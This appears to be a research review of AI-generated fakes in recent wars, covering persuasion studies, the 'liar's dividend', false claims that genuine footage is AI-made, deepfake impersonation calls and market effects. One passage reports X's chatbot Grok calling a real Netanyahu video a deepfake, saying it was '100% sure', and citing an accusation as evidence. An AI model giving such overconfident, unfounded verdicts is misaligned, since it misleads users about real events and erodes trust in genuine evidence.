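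Experiments assign messages at random, but outside them people choose their sources, and much propaganda reaches people who already agree with it. The best evidence from a real war predates generative AI. In a 2018 study, Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas used differences in broadcast signal to compare places in Ukraine that could receive Russian television with places that could not. In the elections of 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in the Donbas, Russian television substantially increased votes for pro-Russian parties. The effect was largest among voters who already leaned strongly towards Russia. Among strongly pro-Western voters it was weaker and sometimes reversed.

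Peisakhin and Rozenas's result is also a reason to take small effects seriously. Television reached the same households day after day, so it could have had its effect without any single broadcast changing many minds. Psychological research also supports the idea that repetition matters. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found in 2018 that people who had seen a false headline once were more likely to rate it as accurate when they saw it again, even a week later.

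How far small effects can build up depends on how quickly each one fades. If a weekly message moves opinion by *e*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives each week, the total levels off at:

*e* ÷ (1 − *r*)

In the social media test, about 0.6 of the effect survived three weeks, so *r*, the share that survives each week, is about 0.84 (0.84³ ≈ 0.6). The total would then level off at roughly six times the effect of one message. A weekly message with an effect of 0.02 standard deviations would end up at about 0.13, well below the 0.36 of one open conversation. This assumes that the tenth message works as well as the first, which is generous, because people get bored and some become suspicious.

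Velez and colleagues found no significant effect in any of their weekly surveys and no rising trend. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This counts against the idea that small amounts of hidden persuasion add up. It is a weak test of repetition, though, because even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, while someone following the 2026 Iran war on X could see that many fakes in a minute.

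## Can real evidence of war now be dismissed as AI-made?

Fakes can also do harm by giving people a reason to reject genuine evidence. Liars can benefit from this doubt, and in *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron described two ways to obtain this "liar's dividend." Someone facing an accusation might produce altered audio or video that seems to contradict it, which they thought risky because others might expose the forgery. Calling the genuine recording a deepfake is safer and takes no technical skill.

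People now use the term for at least three different things:

- Denial by the accused: a politician or government says that a genuine recording of its own conduct is fake. This is what Chesney and Citron had in mind.
- Dismissal by partisans: supporters of one side call evidence fake because it helps the other side, whether or not anyone in the recording denies it.
- General loss of trust: people doubt recordings and messages of every kind, including ones that favour their own side or could keep them safe.

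Experiments have mostly tested denial by the accused, while most of the documented wartime cases involve partisans.

### Does it pay to deny a real recording?

In the largest test, *The Liar’s Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others read an invented statement from the politician claiming that the story was false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

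Against written reports, these claims increased support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average when they stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when they blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable to the politician.

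The claims mostly failed against video. In February 2021, neither blaming opponents nor stressing uncertainty helped the politician. When Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but stressing uncertainty again had no effect. People may have come to trust video less, since the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. But the change could also have come from the timing, just after the midterm elections when partisan feeling was high, or from the use of a different survey platform.

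The politicians could gain support without convincing people that the story was false. Most of the experiments found no clear effect on belief. In the fifth, the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who believed it fell from 44% to about 35%. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a politician who attacks a story may also gain support by seeming willing to stand up to the media.

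One of the experiments compared claiming misinformation with other ways a politician could reply to a written story. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing, and at least as well as a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Politicians could always deny a story, so if a plain denial works nearly as well, deepfakes may help them little.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that false claims of fakery don't work against video. About half of the videos in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. Deepfakes had also become more realistic and more widely discussed. In early 2024 the researchers showed German participants a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them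 to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

| | Schiff and colleagues | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15,287 American adults, of whom 3,467 were in the video conditions | 182 people, most of them students |
| Period | February 2021 to November 2022 | Early 2024 |
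| What they compared the deepfake claim with, after a video | No response | An apology |
| Outcome | Support for the politician | Leadership ability, from 1 to 7 |
| Result with video | No gain in three of four comparisons | A gain of about 1.2 points |

The two results may not conflict, because Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw the clip without a response from the politician. Participants rated the politicians at 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim and at 3.0 after the apology. The apology probably lowered the rating because it confirmed the accusation. If people who saw no response would have given a 4, the apology would account for most of the gap, and the false deepfake claim would have raised ratings very little.

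The experiment does show that people are willing to doubt a genuine video. On a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated", 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated", the clips averaged 5.2 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim, compared with 4.1 and 3.3 after the apology. Participants given the deepfake claim were therefore undecided or mildly suspicious on average. In the researchers' statistical analysis, their suspicion explains only about 0.2 points of the 1.2-point gap, or one-sixth. The harm that a confession does is an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

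None of these experiments concerned war, and all predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026. Viewers who have since seen dozens of realistic fakes may more readily accept the claim that real evidence is AI-made.

### A denial in Sudan that few commenters accepted

In July 2023, three months into Sudan's civil war, a recording spread in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men talked about the 2018 revolution and prominent political leaders. In what he called a joint public statement, Ardol said that AI had generated the recording. He argued that samples of the men's voices were easy to find and that it was now possible to imitate anyone, "even those who are deceased". Investigators found that the recording was genuine.

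Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. Commenters distrusted his claim in 91.4% of them and accepted it in 1.9%. Many thought the conversation was too complicated for AI because it had overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others said his character was already well known. A few mocked him, saying he wasn't important enough to fake.

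Mohamed compared this with an actual deepfake, the recording from March 2024 in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order the killing of civilians. Of 106 comments under a post by an Israeli news presenter who shared it, 82.1% were distrustful and 9.4% trusting. The distrust seems to have come more from doubts about the presenter than from Sudanese readers' skill at recognising fakes. Of the reasons Mohamed identified, 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives and only 10.3% mentioned AI. In another 16.4%, commenters accepted the recording and defended what Burhan seemed to say, for instance arguing that the army had good reason to occupy the buildings.

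So the commenters mostly judged the speaker and the story, and they happened to reach the right answer both times. This habit would also lead them to accept a false denial from a leader they admired. The evidence is thin, because each percentage describes the comments on one post. People who comment on politics are also more partisan than those who only read, and Mohamed had to infer each commenter's beliefs from short remarks.

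Sudan had few AI fakes at the time, and most of the false material there was text or real footage taken out of context. Officials have also made it harder to object to AI on principle by posting an AI-generated video of Jebel Marra, a mountain region in Darfur, on the account of the ruling Sovereign Council.

### Dismissal by partisans

Ardol's phrase about the dead alluded to the most successful false accusation of the Sudanese war. Early in the war, army supporters claimed that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of the RSF, had died and that all later footage of him was AI-made. Prominent politicians repeated the claim. Mohamed cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, in which 378 respondents had seen a video of Dagalo after hearing that he was dead. Of these, 52.6% thought the video was real, and 47.4% thought it was fake or weren't sure. The wartime survey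 is unlikely to represent the whole country, but it is one of the few attempts to measure how many people rejected genuine wartime footage.

According to Mohamed, deepfake detection contradicted the claim that AI had made the footage. Some people who believed he was dead explained the footage with a twin or a humanoid robot, so the doubts did not depend on AI alone. Many Sudanese also had reason to hope he was dead, because they blamed him for their suffering or thought his death might end the war.

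On 28 February 2026, during the Iran war, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. On 3 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Alimardani and Rigot report that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, and that later checks confirmed it was genuine. Alimardani, who works for Witness, told the Reuters Institute that such claims about pictures from Minab were based on remarks such as "the lighting is too good".

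Other people dismissed the same evidence without mentioning AI. Alt News (2026) found that an X user had told a journalist that a photograph of the burial site came from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. DW debunked a viral post claiming that video of the ruined school showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Because these claims include a place and a time, a fact-checker can look for the original pictures and compare them. When someone claims that AI made a photograph, there is no earlier event to check, so refuting the claim usually takes the original file, pictures of the same scene from other angles, or a forensic examination.

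The doubters also had some grounds for suspicion. The Iranian government has often lied, and AI fakes about the same deaths were circulating. On the day Araghchi posted his photograph, Dawn showed that a widely shared picture of the funeral, which contained two identical photo frames, was AI-made. Iran's embassy in Austria had illustrated the deaths with a fake image of a schoolbag. Both fakes portrayed a real event, but they gave people who preferred not to believe it examples to cite.

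Witness received genuine photographs from Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026 that showed blood on a pavement in Shiraz. They showed only the ground, because the photographer risked being seen if they raised the phone. In April Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the January killings. BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh and others debunked it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake helped the Iranian government present all documentation of the killings as suspect, though they don't give an example of an official citing it.

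People in Gaza have had to prove that they are real. Saeed Ismail was 22 when he fled northern Gaza and began raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI invention because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled, and he spent hours arguing that he was real. Garbled writing is a familiar flaw of AI images, but misspelled English is also common on cheap textiles.

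Calling real footage AI-made does not always favour the stronger side. In May 2025 a video spread showing Palestinians cheering as they queued for food at a site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid organisation backed by Israel and the United States. Many people who distrusted the foundation called the video AI-generated, but Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot consider the footage real but its message, that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, deceptive. On that view, the critics challenged the authentic footage rather than the misleading message.

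### How false accusations get made

On 12 March 2026, Netanyahu gave his first press conference since the war began. In one image he seemed to have six fingers on his right hand, and users on X concluded that the broadcast was AI-made and that he might be dead. PolitiFact looked more closely and counted five fingers on each hand.

The next day X's chatbot, Grok, told a user that the hand clearly showed six fingers, "a classic AI artifact", according to BOOM (2026). On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a coffee shop in which he joked about the rumour and held up both hands. NDTV reports that Grok called this video a deepfake too. When the user asked again, it replied that it was "100% sure", according to NewsX (2026). A later video showed him posing for pictures with people outdoors. PolitiFact found that some people doubted both videos, for example because they thought his movements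 should have spilled the coffee.

Some of the reasons in Grok's answers had little to do with the picture. One was that searches turned up no report of the event, which is a poor test for a video posted the same day because new events are always missing from the news at first. Another was that a post had described the clip as the work of an advanced, unreleased AI tool, which treated an accusation as evidence. A chatbot's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but users saw a confident verdict with an explanation. Earlier that month, Grok had made the opposite mistake by labeling fake footage of missiles hitting Tel Aviv as real.

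BOOM writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. This describes the accounts discussing the rumour, but nobody measured how many people in Israel or elsewhere thought he was dead. Netanyahu also had advantages that Saeed Ismail lacked, because several news organisations had reported on the press conference and he could appear in public whenever he liked.

Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator, told BOOM that amateurs now often start with a conclusion and look for anything that fits it. When fact-checkers disproved the claim about six fingers, the people making it moved on to another supposed flaw. People can find such flaws in almost any video, because compression smears moving hands, lenses distort objects at the edge of the picture, and phones sharpen faces automatically. In 2022, a fault in a real video of Putin made his hand seem to pass through a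 microphone, and many people on Twitter took this as proof that he was ill or in hiding.

Detection software can be misused in the same way. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. Someone who wants a particular photograph to be fake can try other tools, or feed them a cropped copy or a screenshot, and publish only the result that suits. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after *n* attempts would be:

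1 − 0.95ⁿ

After 14 attempts the chance is 51%. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts on one picture are not independent, but thousands of people may be testing the same famous photograph. A detector can also correctly find AI-made detail in a picture and still mislead people about the event. The sharpened picture of an American pilot in Kuwait contained such detail, but the pilot had landed there. Alimardani and Rigot warn against treating any use of AI as proof that a picture is false.

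Some manipulated pictures are used to cast doubt on real ones. In April 2024 someone used AI to alter a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital so that he appeared to have a third leg. The altered picture then circulated as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Hagin traced it to the original, but the altered version kept spreading. Its maker is unknown, so it is unclear whether the flaw was deliberate. An obvious fake is more useful than a convincing one, though, to someone who wants to discredit real victims.

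Officials and journalists also add to doubt about real footage when they call something a deepfake too quickly. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a video call with someone they took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Reports described the caller as a deepfake. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility, and the trick may only have involved reused clips from an earlier interview, according to Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* They argue that such labels exaggerate what the technology can do and lead people to doubt other footage.

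### When people doubt everything

Twomey and colleagues also looked for a broader loss of trust in the first months of the war in Ukraine. They collected tweets from 2022 that contained the word "deepfake" together with Zelensky, Putin or Ukraine, and analysed 1,231 of them in English, German and French. Users called real material fake in 60 tweets and correctly identified a deepfake in only 11. In another 85, they doubted footage from the war, in some cases all of it, and in 21 they called the entire war a deepfake.

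These numbers are good evidence that false accusations existed, but weak evidence of how common they were. The search could find only people who used the word "deepfake", so it left out anyone who was fooled by one and the much larger number who watched real footage and believed it. The 60 false accusations make up about 5% of a sample in which every tweet was about deepfakes. Some of the tweets may have been jokes, and others may have come from people paid to spread doubt.

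Ukraine's own videos may have added to the distrust. Its government published a computer-generated film of Paris under bombardment to make Europeans imagine being attacked. In 15 tweets, users responded to videos like this by saying they distrusted Ukraine's other material, including its evidence that Russia was involved in shooting down Flight MH17 in 2014. Warning people about deepfakes carries a similar risk. Twomey and colleagues cite an experiment in which training made participants better at identifying deepfakes but reduced their ability to recognise real videos by 9%. The result is relevant to a question Hwang left open in 2020, whether knowing about deepfakes makes people less willing to believe media in general.

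Distrust is most dangerous when it leads people to doubt a real warning. Alimardani and Rigot write that when Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, some Iranians assumed their government was exaggerating or inventing the deaths, and changed their minds only when they saw the damage themselves. Many were also suspicious of Israel's warnings to leave areas it was about to strike. Some of these warnings were vague or described the city inaccurately, and some came in the middle of the night during the internet blackout. Spoofed official messages and AI-generated emergency alerts were circulating at the same time, so people in Tehran could not easily tell real warnings from fake ones.

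This is the most serious harm in the record, but its size is unknown. Alimardani and Rigot rely on accounts from Iranians, not a survey, and nobody has identified people who died because they ignored a genuine warning. AI was also a minor cause of the distrust, since Iranians had decades of experience of official lies and no reason to trust a military that was bombing them.

The experiments give little support to the idea that each false denial damages trust in general. Schiff and colleagues expected their politicians' claims to reduce trust in the media but found no significant effect. Grohmann and colleagues found none either, although participants who were more inclined to think the genuine clip was manipulated trusted the media less. That relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.20) and may only mean that distrustful people are more likely to judge clips fake. A single statement in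 a survey would not be expected to have the effect that years of exposure might. Trust was also low to begin with, at between 23% and 33% among participants who saw no denial.

### How much of this is older than AI?

People can deny real evidence of atrocities without new technology. In 2017, before the word "deepfake" was in common use, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". The same year, Spain's foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. Chesney and Citron expected the liar's dividend to grow out of the distrust that the phrase "fake news" had already encouraged.

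States have also suppressed evidence before anyone could argue about it. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022, the government cut communications, probably to hide atrocities. A Tigrayan human rights defender, whom Alimardani and Rigot call Almaz, said that opponents edited pictures and videos to discredit her. A blackout requires control of the networks, but anyone with a social media account can call a photograph AI-made, including people far from the war, such as those behind the diaspora accounts that rejected the picture of the graves in Minab.

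Alimardani and Rigot conclude that AI has "democratized" denial. The evidence supports the claim that AI has made denial easier. There is much weaker evidence that it leads people to reject genuine material, because nearly everyone who did so in the documented cases already had a political reason to. Without AI as an explanation, some of them would have called the Minab photograph staged, old or taken in Indonesia, as others did. The Sudanese commenters also took sides according to their existing politics, without much thought about the technology.

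No one has a reliable count of false AI accusations over time, because the Community Notes that mention AI include both correct and mistaken identifications. Researchers could get a better measure by taking a random sample of authenticated war footage from several years and counting how many replies called each item fake, and on what grounds. That would show whether accusations of AI are adding to the total amount of denial or replacing accusations such as "staged" and "Photoshopped".

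The problem may grow because the accusation that real footage is AI-made is becoming more reasonable. A convincing AI video of Dagalo would have taken skill and effort in 2023, but by 2026 ordinary users could generate realistic war footage in minutes. Newsrooms also have reason to be wary, since picture agencies sold them AI-altered photographs from Iran. Many agencies then blocked the supplier, SalamPix, according to DW. Blocking it also shuts out any genuine photographs it has.

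### What investigators say it costs them

Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that AI fakes had not changed how his team examines possible war crimes, but had slowed it down. His investigators can identify obvious fakes quickly. Public doubt is the larger burden, because people question everything and establishing what happened takes longer. Human rights groups that preserve digital evidence for possible trials once had to show where and when someone took a picture. They must now also show that nobody generated or altered it with AI.

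Witness, which examines suspected deepfakes for journalists and activists, received a record number of requests in the first weeks of the 2026 war. Friends were also asking Alimardani, who is Iranian, whether what they saw online was real. Someone can falsely call a genuine picture AI-made in a few seconds, but checking it takes time that experts could have spent on a fake. Hagin told PolitiFact that fakes are also becoming harder for experienced experts to identify.

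Corrections often come after people have stopped paying attention. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation of AI fakery only has to create doubt before then, even if it is later disproved. This is plausible for a photograph of a funeral, which most people see once. It applies less to a court, which may examine the evidence years later and can call witnesses.

They want toolmakers to protect evidence from the moment someone records it. Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let a witness encrypt a recording and control the identifying data attached to it. That data can help prove that a video is genuine, but it can also expose the person who filmed it. During the January crackdown, Iranian guards searched phones at checkpoints and detained people who had protest footage. Systems that attach a verifiable record of a picture's origin were of little use in the 2026 war, because most phones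 do not sign images as they take them.

Investigators can also build a record that does not depend on any single image. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, which monitors abuses in Iran, compiled 1,350 pages on the January crackdown, organised by name. Someone can still call one photograph in such a record fake, but they would also have to account for the people it names.

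## Which predicted uses have happened, and has any fake changed the course of a war?

In January 2023, Byman and colleagues listed eight wartime uses for deepfakes, one of which includes creating doubt about real recordings. People have since attempted all eight with generative AI, at least in some form. Fakes have fooled newspapers, a former president and possibly some Russian generals. There is no confirmed case of a fake changing a battle, a government's decision or the outcome of a war.

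In the table, "none known" means that no reliable account reports an effect. That is weaker than evidence that there was no effect.

| Predicted use | Attempted? | How widely seen | Evidence of belief | Evidence of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimising war and uprisings | Uprisings in Iran and Ukraine; no known pretext for an invasion | 46,000 views for one post about freeing the Evin prisoners | Newsrooms and a minister used the Evin video | None known; no crowd came |
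| Falsifying orders | Yes: Zelensky, Putin, Zaluzhny | Hundreds of thousands of views for the Zelensky video | Only a boast on pro-Kremlin channels | None known |
| Sowing confusion | Yes: invented Russian advances, fake alerts in Iran | Unknown | Some Iranians doubted real warnings; Russian commanders may have believed the advances | Possible, in Russian planning |
| Dividing the ranks | Yes: Zaluzhny, other Ukrainian and Indian officers | Unknown | None known | None known |
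| Undermining popular support | Yes, very often | Hundreds of millions of views in the 2026 Iran war, for fakes of all kinds | Some people who shared them were fooled | None known |
| Polarising societies | Yes, mostly with text | Almost nobody, in STOIC's case | None known | None known |
| Dividing allies | Yes: scandals about Ukraine, fake Polish soldiers | Unknown for most | Members of the US Congress repeated one story | No link shown to any decision on aid |
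| Discrediting leaders | Yes, in nearly every war | 230,000 views for the fake Burhan recording | Politicians shared it, though most commenters distrusted it | None known |

### What the table leaves out

Governments may not have needed a deepfake as a pretext for war. India attacked Pakistan after a real massacre, and Russia had massed its army on Ukraine's border months before it invaded. Calls for an uprising did occur but failed.

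Forgers have tested false orders more thoroughly than most of the other predicted uses. The failures are fairly easy to see because a mass surrender, an evacuation of Belgorod or a march on Kyiv would have been hard to hide, though one soldier leaving a trench because of a video could have gone unnoticed. Byman and colleagues also suggested that a forger could plan a series of deepfakes, using the denial of one to launch the next. The makers of the Zaluzhny videos tried this within six hours, with no visible result.

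The best evidence that fakes affected what people did concerns confusion on the forgers' own side. Byman and colleagues cited the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, who argued that authoritarian regimes often aim disinformation at their own people and lack ways to correct it, so they might enter an "AI-fueled spiral of delusion". Russian units that faked the capture of towns may have caused this on a small scale, if the army did plan operations around their false reports.

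Attempts to divide the ranks have become more specific since the Zaluzhny videos. Ukrinform's *Russia spreads fake news about Ukrainian commander Andrii Biletskyi* describes a 2025 fake in which the commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps appears to say that the government deliberately avoids identifying dead soldiers. The fake combined a cloned voice with a genuine video from 16 May. Soldiers and their families could plausibly share the grievance it plays on, but there is no sign that it changed how any unit fought.

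AI-generated videos of invented soldiers are now the usual way of attacking popular support for the war in Ukraine. In one clip that Tereszcuk examined for DW in November 2025, a weeping conscript says he is 23 and on his way to Chasiv Yar. Ukraine does not conscript men under 25, and Ukrainian viewers were more likely to notice the mistake than foreign ones. In January 2026 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation described a continuing wave of such videos, many about shortages of food and equipment (Kohanets, in *Ukraine Warns AI Fake “Soldier Videos” Flood Social Media*).

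The same method has also been used against Ukraine's allies. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Polish Soldiers Used in Disinformation Campaign* (2026), the videos showed fake Polish soldiers criticising Ukraine, the EU and Poland's own government, and Polish and Ukrainian experts linked them to Russia. Such videos could both polarise Poland and divide it from Ukraine, so a single video can fit more than one of the eight uses.

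Some of the most successful fakes fit none of the eight predicted uses. The altered Pakistani briefing and the pictures of a ruined Tel Aviv made it look to people as if their own side, or the side they favoured, was winning. Byman and colleagues mostly imagined fakes that would demoralise an enemy. People believe a fake victory more easily because they want it to be true.

### Calls and messages to particular people

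Byman and colleagues expected forgers to go beyond public propaganda and target individuals. The evidence that people believed the fakes is strongest for these targeted ones, because some victims have described what happened.

Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a former president of Poland, spoke by video with someone he took to be Petro Poroshenko, the former president of Ukraine. "On the screen I saw Poroshenko, I heard Poroshenko," he said later, according to UNITED24 Media's *Deepfake Poroshenko Tricks Former Polish Leader in Zoom Hoax Orchestrated by Russia*. The callers were two Russian pranksters, Vovan and Lexus. Kwaśniewski said that a similar call had drawn in Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski.

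Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, took a Zoom call in September 2024 from someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Many American officials knew Kuleba well, which made him hard to imitate, but the caller's face and voice matched his. Cardin became suspicious when the caller asked out-of-character questions about the coming US election. The caller also asked whether Cardin supported giving Ukraine long-range missiles. Cardin ended the call, and his office alerted the authorities.

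These callers wanted candid remarks, which can be embarrassing or useful to an enemy. Getting a senator to reveal his opinion about missiles is much easier than changing it. Vovan and Lexus had tricked public figures over the telephone for years before they could use convincing video, so it is unclear how much AI adds. It probably helps most when a target insists on seeing a face.

Other impostors use only text and voice. In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two. Israel and Iran were at war that month, but nothing published connects the messages to the war. Fortune (2025) reported that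 the cable did not identify the recipients, so outsiders cannot ask them whether they were fooled.

The Rubio case was part of a wider pattern. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces impersonations of senior American officials back to at least 2023. The impostors approached officials' relatives, acquaintances and other targets. Some discussed security policy or proposed meetings with the president. Others asked for money, copies of passports, or an authentication code that would give them the victim's contact list. A stolen contact list makes the next approach more believable, so a minor success could lead to a serious breach. The FBI did not name a government behind the campaign, and ordinary criminals also ask for money.

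Fraudsters in Ukraine try to extort money from people, including soldiers' families, by cloning the voices of relatives and military personnel from a few seconds of recorded speech, according to SUD.UA's *Deepfake Attacks on Ukrainians* (2026). An enemy could use the same method to tell a family that a soldier had died, or to persuade a soldier that his family was in danger, but none of the reported cases involves an army doing so.

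### Fakes that moved markets

On the morning of 22 May 2023 a fake picture of black smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It had first appeared on Facebook, on an account that also posted about the QAnon conspiracy theory. The Russian state network RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and a paid account called Bloomberg Feed, unconnected with Bloomberg News, all shared it. The Los Angeles Times article *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3% shortly after 10 a.m. and quickly recovered. An AFP report in The New Arab says the dip was 0.29% and lasted a few minutes.

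The picture probably caused the dip, given the timing, though share prices often move that much for no obvious reason. Traders and trading software react to news before anyone checks it. Prices recovered quickly because the claim was easy to refute. Anyone near the Pentagon could see that the building was not on fire, and the local police said so.

A false post made without AI seems to have had a far larger effect. On 10 March 2026, during the Iran war, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, wrote on X that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. The White House later confirmed that no escort had happened. Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, reports that US crude fell by as much as 19% and that one oil fund lost $84 million of its value in ten minutes. Wright deleted the post, and the Energy Department blamed an "incorrectly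 captioned" video clip. Officials had made several contradictory statements that week, so the post may not explain the whole fall. But traders had better reason to believe Wright than an anonymous picture, because he was in a position to know.

On 30 August, President Trump posted that Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, was being "blown to smithereens" and attached an AI-generated video. Iran denied it, and there was no evidence of an attack. The next day Brent crude, the international benchmark, closed 2.7% higher. McCartney's *Oil settles up by more than 2.5%* attributes the rise to real fighting. Iran had fired missiles at two American bases in Jordan after an attack on its Larak Island. The closing price cannot separate the effect of Trump's post from that of the fighting, but minute-by-minute prices after the post and after the missile reports might.

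European fact-checkers worried in spring 2026 that false stories about Hormuz could encourage speculation and hurt household savings, but they did not show that either had happened (EDMO, *AI and more shaping Gulf War perceptions in Europe*, 2026).

### What armed forces have said

The most specific official statement about the burden of false narratives on military operations comes from India. General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, said at a conference in Singapore on 31 May 2025 that countering them had taken up 15% of the armed forces' effort during Operation Sindoor. Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* presents the narratives as mostly Pakistani, while The Wire's *Armed Forces Diverting Resources to Fight Misinformation Is a Matter of Concern* points out that many of the people who spread them were in India.

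Chauhan's figure is a commander's estimate, and it is unclear what it measures. Losing 15% of pilots' and gunners' time would be much more serious than losing 15% of press officers' and senior staff's time. The figure also covers every kind of falsehood, not only AI fakes. At most 19% of BOOM's fact-checks on the conflict involved AI. If AI took up the same share of the military's work on falsehoods, it would account for about 3% of the military's total effort (0.15 × 0.19). The real share could easily be higher or lower, since a deepfake of a general may take longer to deal with than an old photograph.

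American commanders described the 2026 war mainly as a military success. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told senators in May that his forces had met their objectives in under 40 days (War Department's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also acknowledged that Iran's words were having an effect. He said Iran had lost much of its ability to stop ships in the Strait of Hormuz, but that shipping companies and insurers could still hear its threats "clearly" (Army Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says*, 2026).

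### Did any of it matter?

CSIS's *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days* makes the broadest case that fakes have changed the course of a war. It argues that the United States and Israel won on the battlefield in 2026 while Iran fought back effectively online. Two networks on X had more than a billion views in the first month. According to CSIS, Iran's fabricated victories only had to make American dominance seem disputed, even if people didn't believe them. This prepared audiences for the argument that a corrupt elite was fighting the war at ordinary people's expense.

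The argument is plausible, but the evidence for an effect on opinion is thin. At twenty views a person, a billion views would mean 50 million people. CSIS found that posts about corruption and the cost of the war drew more engagement than posts about Iranian victories, where deepfakes were most useful. It also cites an estimate that 69% of Americans were concerned about higher gas prices from the war. Crude oil had reached $119 a barrel, so they had reason to worry even without seeing Iranian posts.

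The argument that no fake has changed the course of a war is that the turning points can be explained without the fakes. Russia's advance on Kyiv failed because Ukrainians fought, and the fake surrender did not stop them. Indian newsrooms accepted the altered briefing as real, but there is no sign that it affected the ceasefire two days later. Fakes of American defeats spread widely, but American forces kept bombing Iran.

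Iran's threats against shipping kept enough vessels out of the strait to affect the whole world economy. Shipowners had reason to heed them because Iran had attacked some vessels and might have laid mines, so an owner who ignored a true threat could lose a ship. A deepfake of a sunken American fleet had no such weapons behind it and gave nobody a comparable reason to act.

### Might the important cases be secret?

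The public record could be missing the deceptions that worked. In *Government Use of Deepfakes*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian advise democracies to generally avoid deepfakes because discovery would damage their credibility, but accept that rare cases may deserve serious consideration. They tell officials to weigh how easily others could trace a fake to its makers. A government that followed this advice would use few fakes, aim them narrowly and conceal them. Victims would often stay silent too, since an officer who obeyed a fake order has little reason to disclose it. By contrast, Vovan and Lexus's prank calls become public partly because the pranksters want an audience.

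There is a good precedent for long secrecy. Britain hid the double agents who helped to mislead Germany about D-Day until the 1970s.

How much the silence tells us depends on how often such secrets get out. If *n* deceptions have succeeded and each has an independent chance *q* of becoming public, the chance that none has become public is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one in five secret successes becomes public, there is about a 51% chance of hearing about none of three, but only an 11% chance of hearing about none of ten. So a few hidden successes are quite possible, but many are unlikely. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes that each secret comes out independently, which is not true of secrets from the same agency. Decisive effects are also harder to hide than small ones, because people notice when a garrison surrenders, even if they don't learn why.

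### Might the harm build up slowly?

Many small effects could add up without any single identifiable event. This is a reasonable worry about the videos of invented Ukrainian soldiers, which have circulated for at least a year. The research on repetition is mixed. Russian television shifted votes in Ukraine in 2014, but the eight-week chatbot experiment found no accumulation.

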